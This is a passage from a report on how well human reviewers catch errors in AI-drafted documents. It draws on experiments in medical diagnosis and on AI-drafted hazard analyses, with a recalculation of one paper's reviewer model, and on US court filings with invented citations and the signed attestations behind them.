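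| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. After the Purolea letter, FDA asked for an expert reviewer of AI output. That is sensible, but expertise doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will catch most errors.

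The middle column may be more important for managers. When the suggestions were right, the three groups were within three percentage points of each other. If a drafting tool is nearly always right, a department's results will usually look much the same whether its reviewers are novices or experts, and the difference will appear only when the tool fails.

Sánchez cautions against applying these numbers directly to clinics. The AI was fake, its error rate was far higher than that of real products, and the ratings had no consequences for patients. These differences make the experiment weak evidence of how often wrong advice sways experts, though it is still good evidence that such advice can.

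Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or from a human expert. Part of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a general habit of deferring to whoever answered first, which could also affect people reviewing a colleague's specification.

Both of these experiments involved incorrect advice, but the most serious errors in the drug examples were omissions. A small eye-tracking study comes closer to those. Ten readers from the UK's breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without an AI system that marked suspicious areas. Among cancers the AI failed to mark, the median reader found 71% alone but only 39% with the AI. When the AI marked nothing, the readers seem to have treated that as a reason to stop looking, much as Skitka's students did in the flight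 simulator.

The researchers deliberately filled the test set with AI errors, and ten readers is a small sample. But if the result holds for documents, a chemist who would have thought of a diethylene glycol test when starting from scratch may overlook it when reading a draft that looks complete.

### Training people about AI

Another common remedy is to teach reviewers how language models go wrong. A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in what the models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

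Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary reference sources. Half the doctors got the recommendations as the model had written them, and the other half got versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Nobody had to use the AI, but about 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician, a publication that summarises medical research.

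Independent assessors scored the reasoning behind each diagnosis without knowing which group the doctor was in. Doctors with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and those with the planted errors averaged 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Doctors given the planted errors were also less likely to get their first-choice diagnosis right, by about 18 points. Since three of the six recommendations were sound in both groups, the errors probably did more harm on the faulty cases than these averages show.

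The trial can't establish that the training was useless. As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, so there were no untrained doctors to compare them with. Untrained doctors might have done even worse. The trial does show that a training certificate isn't proof that a reviewer can resist bad advice.

The content of the course may also matter. General lessons about AI can teach a doctor that AI output can contain fabricated facts, but the doctor has to know about the disease to notice that a particular diagnosis is wrong. Purolea's owner could have taken the same 20-hour course and still not known that a drug maker must validate its process.

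### Accuracy and confidence cues

A later trial from Lahore University of Management Sciences, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, was designed to test whether on-screen warnings would help more. Its registration describes a similar set-up, with six cases and flawed advice in three of them. This time the advice came from ChatGPT-5.1, and half the doctors would see two cues alongside it.

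The first cue showed them ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, to remind them that it makes mistakes. The second was a colour for each recommendation. The researchers had three AI models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rate their confidence that the recommendation was right, and averaged the ratings. The colour was red if the average was lower than ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but still under 100%, and green only if all three models were completely confident.

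This is a clever design for a single diagnosis because it shows the doctor where to spend extra time, but it would be harder to use on a long document. Suppose an AI system writes a specification with 200 statements, each with a 99% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole document is right is about 13%, so a single colour for the document would nearly always be a warning, and reviewers would soon learn to ignore it.

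A colour for each statement would be more useful, since a reviewer could start with the red ones. But a missing test has no statement to colour. Reviewers might also skip the green passages, where errors would then be most likely to go unnoticed. Mandelli and colleagues' nuclear drafting system inserted markers where evidence was missing, which would help reviewers notice some omissions.

The colours also depend on other AI models detecting the error. The researchers in this trial added the flaws on purpose, so a model judging the advice had a reasonable chance of rating it low. When a model makes its own mistake, others trained on similar material may well make the same one and rate the flawed advice highly. A drug company that wanted to use such signals would have to test them on errors its drafting tool had made.

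### Explanations

An explanation gives the reviewer something to check but can also persuade them. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of explanation in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and a scan. A control group worked without AI. The others got advice from GPT-4, an older model, in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

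Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than the control group. Those who saw a single diagnosis scored 5 points higher than the control group, and those who saw a ranked list scored 2.5 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors.

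The figures on wrong advice are less encouraging. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step version 30.4% of the time and the single diagnosis 30.6% of the time. The comparison is rough because the model didn't fail on exactly the same patients in each format, but it gives little reason to think the reasoning helped radiologists reject bad advice. More of the benefit may have come from radiologists accepting good advice.

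GPT-4's advice was also correct more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave a single diagnosis (75%). Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this and still found an advantage for the reasoning. The advantage disappeared when they looked only at patients for whom all three formats were right or all three were wrong, although this left out the cases in which AI help made the most difference.

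The ranked list had a worse effect. Radiologists adopted its first suggestion 80% of the time when both the diagnosis and its justification were wrong. A list of alternatives looks as if somebody has already weighed them, which may make the first one more convincing. Safety documents often contain such lists, such as a table of design options with reasons for rejecting all but one. A reviewer could take the table as evidence of careful thought even if an AI system generated the rejected options along with the preferred one.

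Across the formats, radiologists were about as likely to follow the advice when the explanation was wrong as when it was correct. This is worrying if explanations are meant to help people check the advice.

In a review of other research, Sánchez reaches a similar view and warns that a persuasive explanation can raise trust without making people better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Sánchez favours more concrete help, such as links to identified sources. For an impurity limit, a link to the toxicology study would be more useful than a paragraph of reasons, because the reviewer can open the study. But a link only helps a reviewer who understands the source.

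### Making the reviewer responsible

Attestation relies on the idea that people check more carefully when they have to answer for the result. Psychologists began testing this on users of automated aids in the 1990s. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, tested accountability as a remedy for automation bias in two groups. In a related experiment with airline pilots in simulated flights, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, found that imposing accountability had no significant effect on the pilots' performance. A later analysis focused instead on pilots who reported having internalised a sense of accountability.

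If feeling accountable matters more than having a formal duty, a signature would help only as far as it makes the signer feel accountable. But careful pilots may be more likely to describe themselves as accountable, in which case neither the feeling nor the signature would make a careless pilot careful.

Accountability did help in a laboratory task in which 52 students had to identify targets in simulated combat with an unreliable aid. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students whom the experimenters held accountable. However, people have much more reason to distrust an aid that is wrong 40% of the time than a good drafting tool.

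A more recent experiment tested something very close to an attestation. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu analysed results from 96 doctors in China, split into four groups. Before starting, the doctors acknowledged a statement about who was responsible for the result. They then diagnosed ten cases each, giving an initial diagnosis, seeing advice from GPT-5.2 and then having the chance to change it.

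| Responsibility | Final diagnoses correct |
|---|---|
| No special statement (control) | 59.2% |
| The doctor is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| The doctor and the AI's developers share responsibility equally | 49.6% |
| Responsibility cues appear when the doctor and the AI disagree | 71.7% |

Full responsibility made almost no difference. With 24 doctors in each group, the experiment couldn't exclude a benefit of up to about 10 percentage points, but it doesn't support the idea that a stronger statement above the signature line improves review. The result for shared responsibility was not quite statistically significant. Confidence in the shared-responsibility group was also a significantly worse guide to whether the doctors were right, so a company should be wary of wording that lets reviewers feel the AI vendor has taken on part of the job.

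The cues at moments of disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 points over the control group. Liu and Wu suggest that these cues encourage doctors to check the diagnosis. But doctors who received them also changed their diagnoses in response to the AI more often than the control group did. They may have improved partly by accepting good advice they would otherwise have rejected, which is valuable but different from catching errors.

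This remedy would not transfer easily to document review. The system could detect a disagreement only because each doctor had already given an answer. A chemist who opens an AI-drafted specification usually hasn't written down a limit beforehand, so the software has nothing to compare with the draft. A firm could ask for the chemist's own figure first, at least for the most important limits. Even then, the software would not prompt a chemist who had made the same mistake as the AI system.

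### Where review worked

Review is sometimes more effective than this. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI note-taking in healthcare, cites a study of notes produced by speech recognition in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

This task was probably easier than Biro's for three reasons. Someone who heard the dictation or has the recording can check the note against what the speaker said. Speech recognition also tends to produce errors that look odd. O'Kane and colleagues mention a dental system that changed an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes, which an orthodontist would probably notice. Finally, reviewers had good reason to expect serious errors because so many of the notes contained them.

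Newer note-taking systems transcribe the conversation and then use a language model to select what to include in the note. O'Kane and colleagues report that most of the model's errors are omissions. In the studies they reviewed, the models left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcript that should have been in the note and invented 1.47% of the sentences they wrote. Reviewers may find the omissions especially hard to spot, so the success with dictated notes may not carry over even to the next generation of the same product.

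Most doctors in a Seoul study also caught an invented fact. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, asked six emergency doctors to write discharge notes for 50 past cases, first without AI and then by editing AI drafts. One draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed the claim, and the least experienced doctor did not.

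The doctors had written their own notes on the same patients earlier that day, so they already knew roughly what each draft should contain. Most reviewers of AI drafts don't have that knowledge. This advantage may explain much of the difference from Biro's result, although a single invented detail is far too little evidence to calculate a catch rate.

Knowing the case gave doctors less protection against omissions. Song and colleagues found six omissions in the drafts, and of the 36 notes that doctors had written without AI for those cases, 21 left out the same item. They take this as a sign that the items weren't important, and they may be right. But in a drug company, a similar overlap would be a warning that reviewers would not notice the omission.

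Independent doctors rated the edited notes slightly lower than the raw AI drafts for completeness and correctness, but higher for conciseness. Reviewers who shorten a good draft can delete something important. Both the drafts and the edited notes scored higher for completeness and correctness than the notes written without AI.

Other studies have found that people fail to benefit from AI that is better than they are. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, 50 doctors worked through difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Medical Economics, a trade magazine for doctors, cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone. It attributes this partly to a tendency, strongest among highly trained experts, to override algorithms even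 after being told that the algorithms are more accurate.

Reviewers can therefore fail by trusting a draft too little as well as too much. If a company rewards its chemists for finding errors in AI drafts, some will change limits that were correct.

A high edit rate is as ambiguous as a decline in the edit rate, which Stein treats only as a possible warning. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* cites a study in which AI models and people extracted data from hospital records, and the person was wrong in nearly half of the disagreements. Interpreting an edit rate therefore requires someone to decide who was right in each disagreement.

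### From short cases to long specifications

Most of these experiments used short tasks and errors more frequent than most companies would accept in a drafting tool. The AI was wrong in 22% of the drafts in Biro's experiment, 30% of Dratsch's test mammograms and half of the altered recommendations in Pakistan. People tend to miss rare errors more often than common ones, so reviewers of a more accurate tool could miss a larger share of its errors than these doctors did.

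On the other hand, a company's reviewers have advantages that the experiments removed. They may have weeks, can ask a colleague or repeat a calculation, and know that patients will take the drug. It isn't clear which of these effects is larger. A company that wants to know its own catch rate will have to measure it.

Longer documents probably make the problem worse. The doctors in Pakistan had 12.5 minutes for each case. At that pace, a reviewer would need about 11 hours to check the 53 sections of the research reactor report that AI drafted in about 90 minutes. Few people can read with full attention for that long, so the reviewer has to choose what to check closely. The experiments with short cases don't test that choice.

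A company might use another AI system to narrow the search for errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested whether several AI models and two commercial review tools could find them. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, because they tended to miss different errors. Litvak had created all seven of the remaining errors by deleting information from a paper.

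That suggests having several AI systems look for mistakes in the text while a person checks it against a separate list of what it should contain. But Litvak did not measure false alarms. If the systems also flagged hundreds of sound passages, the reviewer could have more work than before and might start dismissing the flags without reading them.

The experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) also used an AI model as the reviewer, so it isn't evidence about people, but its method could be useful for testing them. The model checked short financial reports on three companies. Some reports contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period, a figure from another company or two swapped digits. These errors are much like the wrong leak limit in the Idaho reactor draft.

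The reviewing model could see the source only by requesting one line of one company's accounts at a time, and nine requests covered everything it needed. The experimenters used the number of requests to measure how thoroughly it had checked. A drug company could similarly track its chemists' checking by putting the source for each limit behind a separate link. If a specification had nine limits and the reviewer opened only two sources before signing, the record would show that seven limits had not been checked against their sources. Opening all nine would be weaker evidence that the reviewer had checked them, because a reviewer who knew about the count could click through every link in a minute.

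## Hazard analysis: whether the AI or the engineer goes first

In the Seoul study, the emergency doctors wrote their own notes on each patient before they saw the AI's draft, and most of them caught the invented splint. Engineers could likewise look for a system's hazards themselves before they open an AI draft. This takes longer, so a company needs to know how much it helps.

### How a hazard analysis works

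A hazard analysis is an organised search for the ways a system could hurt someone. In an electric water heater, for example, a stuck thermostat can leave the heating element on, raising the pressure until the tank bursts, so the designer adds a relief valve. Lukewarm water is also dangerous, because Legionella bacteria can grow in it. If the analysis covers only overheating, nobody sets a minimum temperature, and nothing in the finished specification shows that a requirement is missing.

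Chemical plants often use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through the design one part at a time and asks what would happen if the temperature, flow or pressure were too high, too low or absent. For each deviation, the team records causes, consequences, safeguards and recommendations in a worksheet.

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) also covers accidents in which every part works as designed. The analyst lists each controller's commands and asks when it would be unsafe to give a command, withhold it, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too early or too late. For example, the heater's thermostat might respond correctly to a low temperature by switching on the element while the tank is empty.

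Both methods take a lot of expert time. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* describes the workshops and review cycles behind a typical car hazard analysis as a growing bottleneck. By contrast, the AI workflow in Liang and Sin's (2026) *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* drafts about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes.

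### How good the AI drafts are

Early AI drafts of hazard analyses were poor. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, 2023) tried STPA with ChatGPT and concluded that its work might be inadequate without human intervention. Thomas (*Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, 2024) had heard of teams already using ChatGPT this way on safety-critical systems, but could not find careful studies of its strengths and limitations. Siddique (*The Competence Shadow*, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Charalampidou and colleagues in which about half of the unsafe commands that ChatGPT-4 listed needed expert correction.

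A draft can also look much better than it is. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-4o, by having them write worksheets from the same plant diagram. The worksheets scored over 86% for similarity to an expert's, but only 19 to 37% of their accident scenarios were valid. These figures don't measure what share of the plant's real hazards the models found, since a draft full of invalid scenarios could still include every important hazard.

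Newer models have also struggled with some of this work. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 cases from real car projects and tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 of them. In every case the car unexpectedly produced drive force, but the traffic, road and weather varied. The models had to describe the danger, then rate its severity, how often the situation arises and how easily people could avoid harm. A standard table converts those three ratings into a safety class, which determines how strict the later safety requirements are.

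The models usually identified who was at risk, but the best score for matching the experts' account of how the accident would happen was only 0.2 out of 1. The best score for the safety class was 0.261 out of 1, with each class weighted equally, compared with 0.171 for a simple set of hand-written rules.

Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made one dangerous error more common. Of the cases that experts thought needed special safety measures, the models rated 41% as needing none, up from 15%. A reviewer who took the written reasoning as a sign of quality would have trusted the worse set of ratings.

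In one example, the experts described a car going downhill towards a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model mentioned neither the slope nor the distance, both of which affect whether the driver can stop. Wu and colleagues count this as an omission by the model, but the scenario in their paper gives the distance and not the slope, so the model's input may not have included the slope. A reviewer working from the same summary might not have known about the slope either.

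Some results are much better. In *Proactive safety reasoning in human-robot collaboration in disassembly*, a system that combined GPT-4.1 with a searchable store of safety knowledge scored 92 for hazard recall, the share of known hazards it found. This is encouraging, but the case study covered only dismantling electric car batteries, so a company can't assume that its own drafts will be as thorough.

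Software can also make an AI model work more systematically. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents an STPA tool that creates a blank entry for each way each command could be unsafe. The model must fill each entry or explain why it doesn't apply. With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe commands per system. But the model also writes the list of controllers and commands that the tool uses to create the entries. If the model leaves out the water heater's low-water switch, the tool creates no entries for the switch, and every entry on the screen can still be complete.

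### Siddique's model of the reviewer

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives a simple calculation of how many hazards a person and an AI system can find together. If the person finds 80% of hazards and the AI finds 70%, together they miss 6% (0.20 × 0.30) and find 94%. This holds only if their misses are independent and the AI's draft doesn't affect what the person notices.

Siddique's model assumes that someone who reads the AI's draft first becomes worse at finding what it lacks, because of four factors that multiply together.

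| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| q_h | Share of hazards the person finds alone | 0.85 |
| q_AI | Share of hazards the AI finds | 0.65 |
| α_frame | Share of possible hazards the reviewer can still think of after seeing how the draft frames the problem | 0.8 |
| β | Share of effort left for finding new hazards after checking the listed ones | 0.3 |
| η_disagree | Share of new findings the reviewer keeps even though the AI didn't list them | 0.7 |
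| γ | Share of the usual time that managers still allow | 0.6 |

Siddique chose these values to illustrate the model, and nobody has measured them in safety engineering.

The three effects on the reviewer's thinking multiply to 0.168 (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7). The share of hazards in the final analysis is then:

q_AI + (1 − q_AI) × 0.168 × γ × q_h = 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.68

If the system has 100 hazards, the AI lists 65 and the reviewer adds three. The same reviewer would have found 85 starting with a blank page.

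Siddique compares this with three other arrangements. In the first, the person and the AI work separately and then combine their lists. In the second, the person does the whole analysis and the AI only handles formatting and cross-referencing. In the third, the person goes first and then asks the AI to look for gaps. The AI then finds some of the 15% that the person missed, but under the model's assumptions, the person's list narrows the AI's search by 30% and the person accepts only 70% of its suggestions. The total is 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65, or 90%.

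### Testing the model

The published results are not directly comparable. The 88% for separate work assumes three people, while the 68% for AI-first review assumes one. Time pressure reduces the AI-first result, but the human-first formula omits it, even though Siddique defines that arrangement as subject to time pressure too. The last two columns below show each result recalculated for one person, first with full time and then with Siddique's 40% cut.

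| Arrangement | Published result | One person, full time | One person, 40% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 85% | 85% | 51% |
| AI drafts, person reviews | 68% | 70% | 68% |
| Person and AI work separately | 88% | 84% | 76% |
| Person analyses, AI formats | 84% | 84% | 50% |
| Person analyses, AI looks for gaps | 90% | 90% | 67% |

Engineers who go first do much better when they have the full time. But if managers cut the time by 40% for both orders, human-first work does no better than AI-first review. A company that asks its engineers to go first and still expects to save 40% of their time may therefore gain nothing from the change.

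The 84% for separate work is slightly lower than the person's own 85%, which can't be right if the final analysis keeps everything on both lists. The formula subtracts 12 percentage points for hazards that everyone misses, but the person's 85% doesn't include that deduction. With the same deduction, the person alone would find 77.5%, so the AI adds about seven points. In the three-person version, the AI adds only about 0.2 points because the three people have already found nearly everything that isn't a shared blind spot.

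Siddique also gives a formula for how good the AI must be before AI-first review matches the person alone. The paper prints the answer as 0.74, but these inputs give about 0.84:

0.85 × (1 − 0.168 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85) = 0.836

A company using the printed threshold could switch to AI-first review much too early. With an AI that finds 74% of hazards, AI-first review would find only 76%, well below the person's 85%.

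With the other inputs unchanged, AI-first review finds more hazards than human-first work once the AI finds about 91% of them. If the AI finds 95%, AI-first review also reaches about 95%, while human-first work reaches 92% because the person rejects some good suggestions. In the formulas, the effect of a tool therefore depends on both its capability and how people use it, which contradicts Siddique's claim that the effect depends on how people use the tool, "not how capable it is".

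Even then, the reviewer finds less than a tenth of what the AI missed (0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85, or 8.6%). The good result comes almost entirely from the AI, so the review would offer little protection if the AI did badly on an unusual design.

The assumed loss of ability may be too large. A reviewer who spends 30% of the usual effort searching for hazards probably finds more than 30% of the usual number, because the easiest ones tend to come first. In the eye-tracking study of breast screening, readers kept about 55% (39% ÷ 71%) of their ability to find cancers that the AI had failed to mark, whereas Siddique's reviewer keeps 10%. Using 55% in the AI-first formula gives a total of 81%, much closer to 85% but still below it. The study was small, and radiology differs from hazard analysis, but the comparison suggests that the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

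The model also doesn't account for false hazards. If most of a draft's scenarios are invalid, as in Lee and colleagues' worksheets, the reviewer must spend time removing them. That could make AI-first review less attractive even if the AI found every real hazard.

### Cheaper ways to go first

Siddique gives an example in which managers cut a safety analysis from 40 hours to 24. A full separate analysis would take the original 40 hours, plus time to compare it with the AI's. The AI could still improve the result, but it would save little or no expert time. The extra work is easiest to justify when a missed hazard could kill someone and no later test is likely to reveal it.

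In a quicker version, the engineer spends an hour writing down the hazards they expect, and the software keeps the AI draft locked until they save the list. Siddique cites research by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures that made people think for themselves significantly reduced over-reliance on AI.

How much such a list would help depends on how many of the hazards missed by the AI it contains. In Siddique's example, a list containing half of them would raise the total from 68% to about 84%, and a list containing a fifth would raise it to about 74% (both fractions are invented). The lower figure may be more realistic, because people working quickly tend to write down the obvious hazards, which the AI will probably list too. The engineer could get more from the hour by starting with situations that drafts tend to neglect, such as maintenance, unusual weather or a user who ignores the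 instructions.

The list is also a more useful record than a signature. If the engineer dates it and explains each difference from the AI's draft, it would help an auditor tell a careful analysis from a draft that someone merely accepted. It would not help if the engineer had asked another AI system to write the list.

### A check for each unit of work

Siddique recommends choosing the arrangement separately for each activity in a project. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, develops a similar idea into a detailed framework. An engineering team divides a job into units of work and writes a record for each one. The record states what the result must achieve, whether AI may take part, how the team will decide whether to accept the result and, where relevant, what happens if it fails. The team can choose among five approaches:

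- A fixed computer program checks the AI's output and accepts or rejects it.
- A statistical test, calibrated on earlier examples, decides which outputs to accept.
- A named person either accepts an AI draft or does the work with AI advice.
- An established engineering tool does the work, because AI would add nothing useful.
- AI takes no part, usually because people do the work.

The statistical approach suits only work that recurs in much the same form. In the simplest case, a company would need 299 accepted outputs with no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is no more than 1%. A firm that writes hundreds of similar ingredient specifications might collect that many, but the designer of a one-off reactor could not.

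When a person decides, the framework guarantees only that someone with the right authority made a recorded decision. Tan says explicitly that this doesn't make the decision correct. A company can add a rule that reviewers form their own judgement before seeing the AI's material, but the framework doesn't require one. A company could therefore follow the framework and still have the weak AI-first review that Siddique describes.

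### The wing spar and its 23 checks

Tan tried the framework on a segment of an aluminium wing spar, the beam that carries much of the load in a wing. The job had 17 units of work, and in one of them an automatic check determined whether the AI's output was accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program to create a computer model of the spar's shape, and a separate program compared the shape with an approved description, including the outlines, holes and stiffeners. Tan had first tried the checking program on 32 test cases, some with deliberate errors, and it gave the correct result each time. Claude's spar model passed all 23 checks at the first attempt.

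This is good evidence that the shape matched the description, but it doesn't show that the description was right. If the description had put a hole in the wrong place, an AI that copied the mistake would have passed and one that corrected it would have failed.

Tan therefore separates a requirement from its "approved formalization", the version that a computer can check. The requirement might be that the spar mustn't bend permanently under load. The checkable version has to specify which stress to calculate, where, and what limit to apply. A checking program can apply those instructions perfectly even if they leave out part of what the engineers wanted.

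The stress analysis had a gap of this kind. Engineers calculate stress by dividing the part into small elements, then repeat the calculation with smaller ones to see whether the answer settles. Near a sharp corner or a clamp, the calculated stress may keep rising instead. Tan's rule allowed for this at the clamped end of the spar by leaving that area out of the main stress figure. But the highest remaining stress was at the other end, where the load was applied, and the rule didn't cover a problem there.

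At that end, the calculated stress rose from 182.6 to 246.5 megapascals when the elements became smaller, a change of about 26%. The metal's limit was 469 megapascals, so a rule that compared only the stress with the limit would have passed the spar with an apparently ample margin. Because the actual rule also allowed a change of no more than 5%, the program withheld a pass and the question went to human judgement.

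AI had helped draft the acceptance criteria, and Tan had reviewed and approved them before the analysis. This was a small, real case of a person approving an AI-assisted specification with a gap in it. A second condition, which Tan had set before seeing any results, exposed the gap, though another reading of the criteria might also have found it.

That condition could catch only certain gaps. The criteria covered stress and buckling, so if the spar also had to resist metal fatigue, the condition would have missed the omission because the analysis had no fatigue criterion to fail. The study is also limited evidence for the framework as a whole, because Tan ran the job once, made all the human decisions and had no comparison with ordinary engineering practice.

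Automatic checks can even widen a gap if they change what people look at. A company that automates part of a review will naturally tell its reviewers to concentrate on the rest, and Tan warns that nobody then checks anything outside both parts. For the water heater, a program could confirm that every listed hazard has a safeguard, and an engineer could confirm that each safeguard is strong enough, without either check covering lukewarm water. If engineers have time to go first on only one part of the job, it should probably be the list of what the analysis has to cover.

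## Attestation: court filings written with AI

An engineer who lists hazards before opening an AI draft leaves some evidence of having thought about them. Most organisations ask for much less, usually a signature under a statement that someone has reviewed the document. US court filings are a good place to see what such an attestation achieves, because lawyers had been certifying them this way for decades before AI drafting arrived, and one common AI error, citing a case that doesn't exist, is easy to confirm.

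### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers most papers filed in civil cases in US federal trial courts. Crushendo's *Rule 11*, a study aid for law students, reproduces the rule and the drafting committee's notes. A lawyer, or a party without one, must sign each paper. Whoever presents the paper certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in law and that its factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation. They certify this to the best of their knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". A judge can impose sanctions if the inquiry was inadequate, even if the signer sincerely believed what the paper said.

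The signature also used to certify that the signer had read the paper. The committee dropped that statement in 1993 as unnecessary, since the signer's other duties obviously require reading it.

A 1991 Supreme Court decision, *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications*, shows how little a signature can reveal about the inquiry behind it. According to the text on Justia, a publisher of trade directories and its lawyers signed papers accusing a competitor of copying ten entries that contained deliberate mistakes. The judge's clerk spent an hour phoning the businesses listed and found that nine of the ten entries contained no mistake. The risk of sanctions hadn't led anyone at the company to make those calls. The Supreme Court held that the company could be sanctioned for its signature even without bad faith, because signing "denotes merit".

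Richmond (2025), in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, observes that lawyers often sign court documents without considering what the act means.

### Mata v. Avianca

In the first prominent AI case, a passenger claimed that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a brief, and ChatGPT invented at least six of the court decisions the brief cited. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in the federal court hearing the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief, declaring under penalty of perjury that it was true.

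According to Judge Castel's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca*, LoDuca read the filing before signing it. He checked that it flowed and had no large grammatical errors, but didn't look up any of the cases it cited. He trusted Schwartz, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years. He knew that Schwartz didn't practise in federal court, yet there is no evidence that he asked about the research.

The airline's lawyers reported two weeks later that they couldn't find most of the cases. Schwartz and LoDuca stood by the cases for another two months, and in June 2023 Castel ordered the two men and their firm to pay $5,000. The penalty was partly for what they did after the filing, and Castel wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem promptly. They also had to write to each judge to whom ChatGPT had falsely attributed a decision, according to ABA Journal's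 *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*.

Castel knew whom to hold responsible because LoDuca had signed the filing. But having to sign had not made LoDuca check the cases, and the airline's lawyers found the error.

### Special certificates for AI

Some judges responded by asking for a second attestation. Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, was among the first. Lawyers use his form, the Northern District of Texas' *Certificate Regarding Judge-Specific Requirements*, to certify either that generative AI will draft no part of any filing or that a human being will check whatever it drafts "using print reporters or traditional legal databases". According to Akin Gump's *Federal Courtrooms Start Mandating Disclosure Regarding the Use of AI* (2023), Starr's reasons were that AI systems make things up and can be biased, and that neither they nor their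 makers swear an oath as lawyers do.

The strongest argument for the certificate in 2023 was that many lawyers didn't know AI could make up cases. Schwartz had assumed that ChatGPT was "like a super search engine" and couldn't invent one. A lawyer who had to sign Starr's form would at least have learned of the risk.

The certificate is weak evidence that lawyers check their filings. Lawyers file it with their notice of appearance, according to Hunton's *Will Mandatory Generative AI Use Certifications Become The Norm In Legal Filings?*, so they sign it before writing most of the documents it covers. It also joins its two promises with "or", so the judge can't tell from a signed form whether the lawyer plans to use AI.

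The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered a similar rule. It would have required lawyers to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a person had checked its text for accuracy. The court received 13 comments, and many commenters argued that existing rules already required accurate filings. The court dropped the proposal and posted a reminder on its website instead.

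Chief Judge Elrod (2026) describes this history in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, an order sanctioning a lawyer for the conduct the rule was meant to prevent. The lawyer was appealing sanctions that a trial judge had imposed on a colleague for failing to investigate a client's claims. Her brief contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements of law or fact. The court fined her $2,500.

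Even if the court had adopted the certificate, the lawyer could probably have signed it, given what she was willing to tell the court. When it ordered her to explain the errors, she at first didn't mention AI, and later said that she had used it only to organise her arguments and shorten paragraphs. The court learned more by asking her directly how she had verified the brief's factual claims. She described no steps, and it concluded that she had taken none.

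Several local courts in Florida had required lawyers to disclose AI use and certify accuracy, so lawyers' duties varied from place to place. In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court, in *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026), barred these local requirements. It amended the statewide rule so that anyone who signs a filing represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited".

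That is a better attestation than Starr's because it describes the document, not the signer's working habits. Anyone with access to a legal database can check it, whether a person or an AI wrote the filing. The phrase "to the best of the signer's knowledge" qualifies another part of the same rule but not this one, so an honest mistake may be no defence. However, the attestation covers only citations, so a lawyer could comply fully and still leave out the client's best argument.

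### What the count of invented citations can show

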